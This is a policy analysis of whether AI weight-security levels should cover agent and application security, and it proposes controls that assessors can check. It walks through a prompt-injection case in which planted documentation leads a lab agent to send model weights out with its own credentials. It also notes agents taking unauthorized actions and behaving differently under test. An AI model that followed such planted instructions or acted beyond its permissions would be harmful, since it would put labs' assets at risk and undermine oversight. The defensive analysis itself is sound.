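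Supporting documents impose the earliest duty because the certificate holder has to respond to a weakness whether or not anyone has added it to a list. The holder may still be unprotected on day 0, because it may take weeks to discover that the attack affects its agent, and its own analysis may be too optimistic. In the meantime, the certificate remains valid even though the agent's resistance is in doubt.

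Under any of these arrangements, broad requirements can cover new attacks immediately. If the company's assessment already required human approval before the agent sent a private file outside the company, that rule covers the new attack on day 0. The approval might still fail, since a busy employee could click "yes" without reading. But the assessor wouldn't need a new catalog entry to see that an agent without the approval step broke the rule.

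Suppose the company finds a fix on day 3. Under the EUCC, products sold as certified must be strictly identical to the evaluated product. The European Commission lists fixing an exploitable weakness as an example of a major change, and major changes should lead to a new evaluation. The company could then have a certified agent with a known weakness, or a safer one that it can't yet sell as certified. For a new smart card chip, ENISA expects about three person-months of testing at AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators can assess a manufacturer's patching procedure in advance, which may shorten the wait, but a developer that releases several versions of an agent a day would struggle to keep its certificate up to date.

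## Should changing threats keep application security out of the weight-security levels?

The case for keeping application security out of the weight-security levels starts from how fast the threats change. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Threats to AI applications and agents change faster than anyone can rewrite a set of security levels.
2. If the levels cover application security and nobody rewrites them, they go out of date and give false assurance.
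3. If somebody rewrites them constantly, nobody can compare a level reached one year with the same level reached the next.
4. Threats to model weights, and the measures against them, change slowly enough for the levels to keep up.
5. The levels should therefore cover the protection of weights and leave application security to other documents.

This argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it have been published. ADTmag (2025), a trade magazine for software developers, comes close to stating the premise about application threats. When NIST planned to release its first draft overlay for AI systems in the 2026 fiscal year, the magazine called that "an eternity in AI development terms". This criticism of the timetable doesn't settle what a set of levels should cover.

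The argument also depends on two doubtful assumptions that the list leaves out. One is that a new threat makes an old requirement obsolete. The other is that an assessor can judge the safety of the weights without examining the company's agents.

### New threats and familiar controls

Application threats do change quickly. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a February 2026 count by the security firm Koi.ai, which found that 824 of about 10,700 add-on "skills" on ClawHub, a public marketplace for AI agents, were harmful (almost 8 percent). The harmful skills opened backdoors that gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach. ADTmag's impatience also looks justified, since that fiscal year ended without a draft overlay for agents.

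But a malicious skill is a harmful program from a public source, which is an old problem. A company that let its agents install only add-ons it had checked would have blocked most of the 824 without knowing about any of them beforehand. Likewise, most of the controls OWASP recommended in its 2023 list were still in the 2025 list.

Six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents on May 1, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organizations to handle AI security, including the security of agents, within established cybersecurity frameworks and not as a separate discipline. The agencies reason that AI systems are still IT systems, which run on hardware and software and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT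 systems.

One of the agencies' examples is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. Its owner gives it broad access to payments, mail and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with more authority than the person directing it. The remedies the agencies recommend are also mostly familiar: narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire when the task is done, and a fresh check at every request.

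The agencies mean general frameworks, such as NIST's guidance on "zero trust", under which a system checks every request regardless of its source. A company could follow their advice without any change to RAND's levels. But the advice counts against the idea that agents are too changeable for any established framework. Australia added AI controls to its own framework the following month. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that the June 2026 edition of the government's Information Security Manual requires secure deletion of the prompts and outputs of chat sessions. IDM also notes questions the manual leaves open, such as how to assess the security competence of an AI coding agent.

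The agencies acknowledge that familiar controls do not cover everything. They call the relevant standards immature and warn that tests of an agent's security can give different results after a small change in wording, and that agents may behave differently during a test. They say such gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

Writing "the agent resists prompt injection" into a level is a serious problem because an assessor has no reliable way to confirm that an agent meets the requirement. The speed at which attacks change is not the cause, since the problem would remain even if attackers invented nothing new for the next five years. An assessor can, however, check a limit on the agent's permissions today, and that limit will mean the same thing after ten more injection techniques appear.

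The guidance also shows that parts of a document can age at different rates. Its advice on permissions was current on the day of publication, but its description of threat catalogs was already partly out of date. The agencies wrote that OWASP's 2025 LLM list and ATLAS focus on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. By then, ATLAS had been adding agent techniques since September 2025, and OWASP's agentic list, which the agencies include in their further reading, was almost five months old.

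### False assurance and comparability

The worry about false assurance is reasonable, because a company can keep meeting RAND's 2024 benchmark after attackers have found ways around it.

Leaving applications out of the levels can also mislead people. Anyone who hears that a company is at SL3 will assume that a criminal syndicate probably couldn't steal its weights. If the assessor never examined an agent that has permission to read those weights, that assumption may be wrong from the day the company is rated.

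Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their version of the framework as conditional, meaning that it sets out the security a company probably needs to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker. RAND's weight levels have the same form. If SL3 means that syndicates are unlikely to get the weights, then every route a syndicate could use to get them is relevant, whether it runs through a window, an employee or a chatbot. That includes routes classed as application security.

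Frequently rewriting the levels would make security claims harder to compare, just as yearly editions of FIPS 140 would have made it harder for buyers to compare encryption modules. Adding the year to the label would make each claim precise, but customers would still have to work out what had changed.

However, no assessor currently certifies companies against RAND's levels, so there is less comparability to lose than the argument implies. The loss also depends on what the editors change. Adding an example attack for testers to try would reduce comparability much less than introducing a new set of requirements.

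### How stable weight protection is

The premise about weights is true of walls and doors, but less true of the chips that hold the weights while a model runs. Thiergart and colleagues describe a "composition attack", which current chips have no defense against. In this attack, the attacker controls the computer that a chip sits in. The chip blocks any operation that the company hasn't authorized, so the attacker combines small authorized operations that together carry data out.

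Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could restrict the chip to larger blocks of operations that it has already verified, alone and in combination. Neither approach is ready to become a fixed requirement. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, companies might have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across distant data centers.

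AI tools may also change which attackers can use the old methods. If a fast-changing threat were enough to exclude a subject, the SL5 standard would have to omit part of chip security, which would be odd for a document about protecting weights.

The best protections for weights, such as the hardware limit on outgoing data, work against any technique, and someone could defend the argument from speed on that basis. But permission limits on agents work the same way, because an agent without permission to open a file can't open it, however cleverly an attacker words the request.

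Controls that have to recognize an attack, such as prompt filters and detectors for poisoned data, become outdated quickly. Permissions, isolation, human approval and limits on data flow work without recognizing the attack, so they become outdated slowly. Weight protection and application security each include both kinds of control, so this distinction is more useful than the one between the two fields.

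### Better reasons for separate scales

Two other considerations support separation more strongly than speed does. The first is that companies order chips and shielded buildings years ahead and need stable requirements, which an annual debate about agents could reopen. This is a good reason to revise the parts on different schedules, but it doesn't show that they need separate grades, because editors can update the chapter on agents without changing the one on buildings.

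The other is that agents may need a scale with different steps. RAND sorts its levels by attacker, which suits weight theft because states will try methods that amateurs lack the resources to use. Amateurs can try prompt injection, however, so the main difference between agents is usually how much harm each could do.

The allied agencies therefore advise organizations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and additional approval by a person when the stakes are high. An agent that pays invoices needs far stricter controls than one that sorts support tickets, even though both may face the same attackers using the same techniques. RAND's separate levels for algorithmic insights are a precedent for giving assets other than weights their own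 scale.

Most companies that use agents also have no weights to protect. A bank that runs its agents on a rented model could never qualify for a weight-security level, so adding application security to those levels would not protect the bank's customers.

Separation wouldn't help those customers either unless someone writes a graded scale for application security. NIST's planned overlays have no grades, and neither do ETSI's and ISO's standards for AI security. The nearest candidate is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. A federal request for information on agent security did draw more than 500 responses, which will inform NIST's overlay for agents, according to NIST's center for applied cybersecurity (NCCoE, 2026).

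Nobody can test resistance to prompt injection well, so it is fair to argue that leaving it out of the weight-security levels is better than giving it a misleading grade. That argument is weak for permissions, approvals and logs, which assessors can already check.

Ungraded guidance can still have some legal force. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) expects the allied guidance to shape companies' duties of care, so a company that ignored it might have to justify that in court. But a court usually reviews the matter after the damage is done, and a customer could use a grade before signing the contract.

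### An agent that can reach the weights

So far, separating application security from the weight-security levels looks workable for an agent that handles customers' mail, but it works much less well for an agent inside the lab that trained the model.

The allied agencies say that organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks. AI developers are moving in the opposite direction. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

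The program that runs a model reads the weights, but the model itself only receives and returns text, so running on the weights doesn't give it access to them. A research agent may need more access, because some tasks, such as fine-tuning a model or studying its internal calculations, require programs that read the weights directly. It is convenient to give the agent an account that can read the weights.

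Suppose a laboratory has done this, and an attacker wants the weights:

1. The attacker hides instructions in the documentation of a public software package that the agent is likely to consult.
2. The agent reads the documentation during an ordinary task and follows the instructions.
3. It opens the weights with its own valid credentials.
4. It sends them out with a file-transfer tool that it normally uses to share results.
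5. The logs record an authorized agent using an authorized tool.

OWASP would call everything up to the third step goal hijacking, which is an application problem, but the result is the theft that RAND's levels are meant to prevent.

The example also exposes a gap in RAND's 2024 scope, which excludes prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution. The attacker here runs no code, and the agent only uses a tool it already has, so the exclusion, read literally, would leave this theft off the list. The exclusion made more sense when most language models could only answer questions, and RAND should remove it in a revision.

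RAND's attacker classes are also hard to apply here. An employee with access to the weights belongs to OC3. The attacker in the example may be an amateur with almost no budget, but gains an insider's access through the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent as an insider threat that can use its legitimate access to take data while it appears to work normally. If such an amateur succeeds, the laboratory has failed to stop an OC1 attacker, and so hasn't met even the definition of SL1, regardless of its other security measures.

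An agent may put weights at risk without any attacker being involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions against outside organizations. A laboratory that gives an agent access to its weights relies both on the agent's behavior and on its own ability to keep attackers' text away from the agent.

A fast network connection makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical case, transferring a two-terabyte model out at ten gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, so a person reviewing the logs the next morning would be too late to stop it. If hardware limited the connection to one megabit per second, the transfer would take months, and the laboratory would have time to notice.

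But the limit protects only the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can convey an algorithmic insight, and an agent could send those in a fraction of a second under almost any limit. The same agent may therefore be safe enough under one of RAND's scales but not under the other.

### Requirements that the level needs whatever the catalogs list

Some controls on agents protect the weights, so a weight-security level is incomplete without them. None of the controls below depends on which injection techniques OWASP or MITRE has published.

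| Requirement | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|
| No agent has a standing permission to read or copy the weights | Compare the agents' accounts with the permissions on the weight store |
| Each agent has its own identity and short-lived credentials, and never uses an employee's | Inspect the accounts and keys |
| Code written by agents runs away from the weights until people have reviewed, tested and signed it | Try to run unsigned code beside the weights |
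| Two people approve any transfer of weights, and an agent never counts as one of them | Attempt a transfer with one approval |
| Hardware limits the data that can leave the weight store | Measure the flow at the boundary |
| No agent can widen its own permissions or alter the logs | Attempt both from an agent's account |

The SL5 draft already has most of the measures on code, approval and data flow. For sensitive operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people, at least one from the highest staff level, and suggest enforcing this by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. The measures on identity, permissions and logs follow the allied guidance. NCCoE adds a reason for the rule about employees' credentials: when an agent uses a person's account, nobody can later prove which of them acted.

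An assessor can test the whole set without knowing anything about prompt injection. The company gives a human tester the agent's account and tools, and the tester tries to get the weights out. This shows whether the weights would still be safe if an attacker had completely fooled the model. NIST's control on data theft, which the SL5 draft includes, already calls for regular tests of this general kind and leaves their frequency to the organization. A level could set the frequency and require the tester to start from the agent's account. A person may miss a long chain of small steps that an agent would find, so the tester should have an agent to help.

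The SL5 draft requires all code near the weights to be tested and signed, including code that an agent wrote. Human code review takes time, so a laboratory in a hurry will want to hand it to another AI model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs that attackers design to compromise AI-based code review. If an AI reviewer's approval were enough for a signature, an attacker who fooled the reviewer could get code into the enclave, and the security of the weights would again depend on resistance to prompt injection. The level therefore has to specify who may sign the code.

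The requirements also slow research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the delay, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for less capable models to carry out. A laboratory may still decide not to meet the requirements because of the delay, but then it shouldn't claim the level.

The SL5 draft covers only the highest level, but laboratories at lower levels will have research agents too. RAND's scoring rule alone would put defenses against prompt-triggered code execution in SL1, so the ban on standing access probably belongs there as well. The ban also costs very little. Hardware limits and two-person review could start at higher levels.

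Much of application security can stay outside the weight-security levels. The levels don't need to list current jailbreaks, specify which filter to buy, or protect a customer's mail when that customer's agent has no route to the weights.

### Four designs for the same laboratory

Suppose the laboratory wants to claim SL3 while its research agent still has permission to read the weights. Months later, researchers publish a new way to manipulate such agents. The four designs below would treat the agent differently.

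| Design | Before the new technique | After the new technique | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application security inside the levels | The assessor examines the agent along with everything else | The text stays the same until the next edition | One grade mixes weight theft with unrelated failures |
| Separate catalog without grades | Nobody has to examine the agent | The security team may read about the technique within weeks | The laboratory can claim SL3 with the agent wide open |
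| Separate graded standard | An application assessor examines the agent, perhaps without considering the weights | The agent keeps its grade until the standard changes or someone reassesses it | Each assessor may leave the agent to the other |
| Stable outcomes in the level, with a changing external list | The assessor checks whether the agent could get the weights out | The laboratory tests the agent against the technique once it is on the list | Somebody has to maintain the list and pay for repeated tests |

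If the levels included all of application security, one document would cover every route to the weights. The assessor would find the agent's permission and refuse SL3. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company has to meet every requirement to keep its level. If a laboratory's public chatbot leaked a customer's address, the laboratory could lose its weight-security level even though the weights were never in danger. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell what the level meant. The editors would also have to keep up with changes in filters and detectors, which is the strongest part of the argument from speed.

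A separate catalog is the fastest and cheapest of the four designs. A good security team would use it to find the problem, and the allied agencies recommend OWASP's and MITRE's catalogs for this purpose. But because a careless team could ignore the catalog and still claim SL3, this design is the worst of the four for this laboratory unless the level has its own limits on agents.

A separate graded standard would give the bank and its customers something to compare. It might still miss the risk at the laboratory, where the person who assesses weight security might treat the agent as an application and leave it to a colleague. That colleague might grade it on how well it protects users' data without knowing that it can open the weights. The weight level could close this gap by requiring a minimum application grade for any agent near the weights. But even the highest grade wouldn't justify standing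 access to them while nobody can measure resistance to prompt injection.

Levels that state stable outcomes handle this case best. The level would require, for example, that no agent can cause the weights to leave the laboratory, whatever instructions it receives. That requirement could stay the same for ten years, while the external list would supply attacks for the tests, much as supporting documents do for smart cards. The laboratory would fail its first assessment because of the agent's permission, long before anyone published the new technique. Once the laboratory had removed the permission, the new technique would give the testers another attack to try but probably wouldn't change the result.

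This design has its own weaknesses. An outcome alone is vague enough that two assessors could disagree about whether a laboratory had achieved it, so the level also needs the specific requirements on permissions, signatures and data flow. A laboratory could lose its level without changing anything if testers found a better attack. The outcome also covers only the weights, so the bank's agents would still need their own graded standard. The two designs are compatible, and a laboratory with both weights and customers could use the weight level for its research agents and the application standard for its products.

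Somebody would also have to manage the list. MITRE's ATLAS catalog could supply the names of techniques, but it doesn't include instructions for trying each attack or criteria for passing. Laboratories and national authorities do this work together for smart cards, but RAND's levels have no such group yet.
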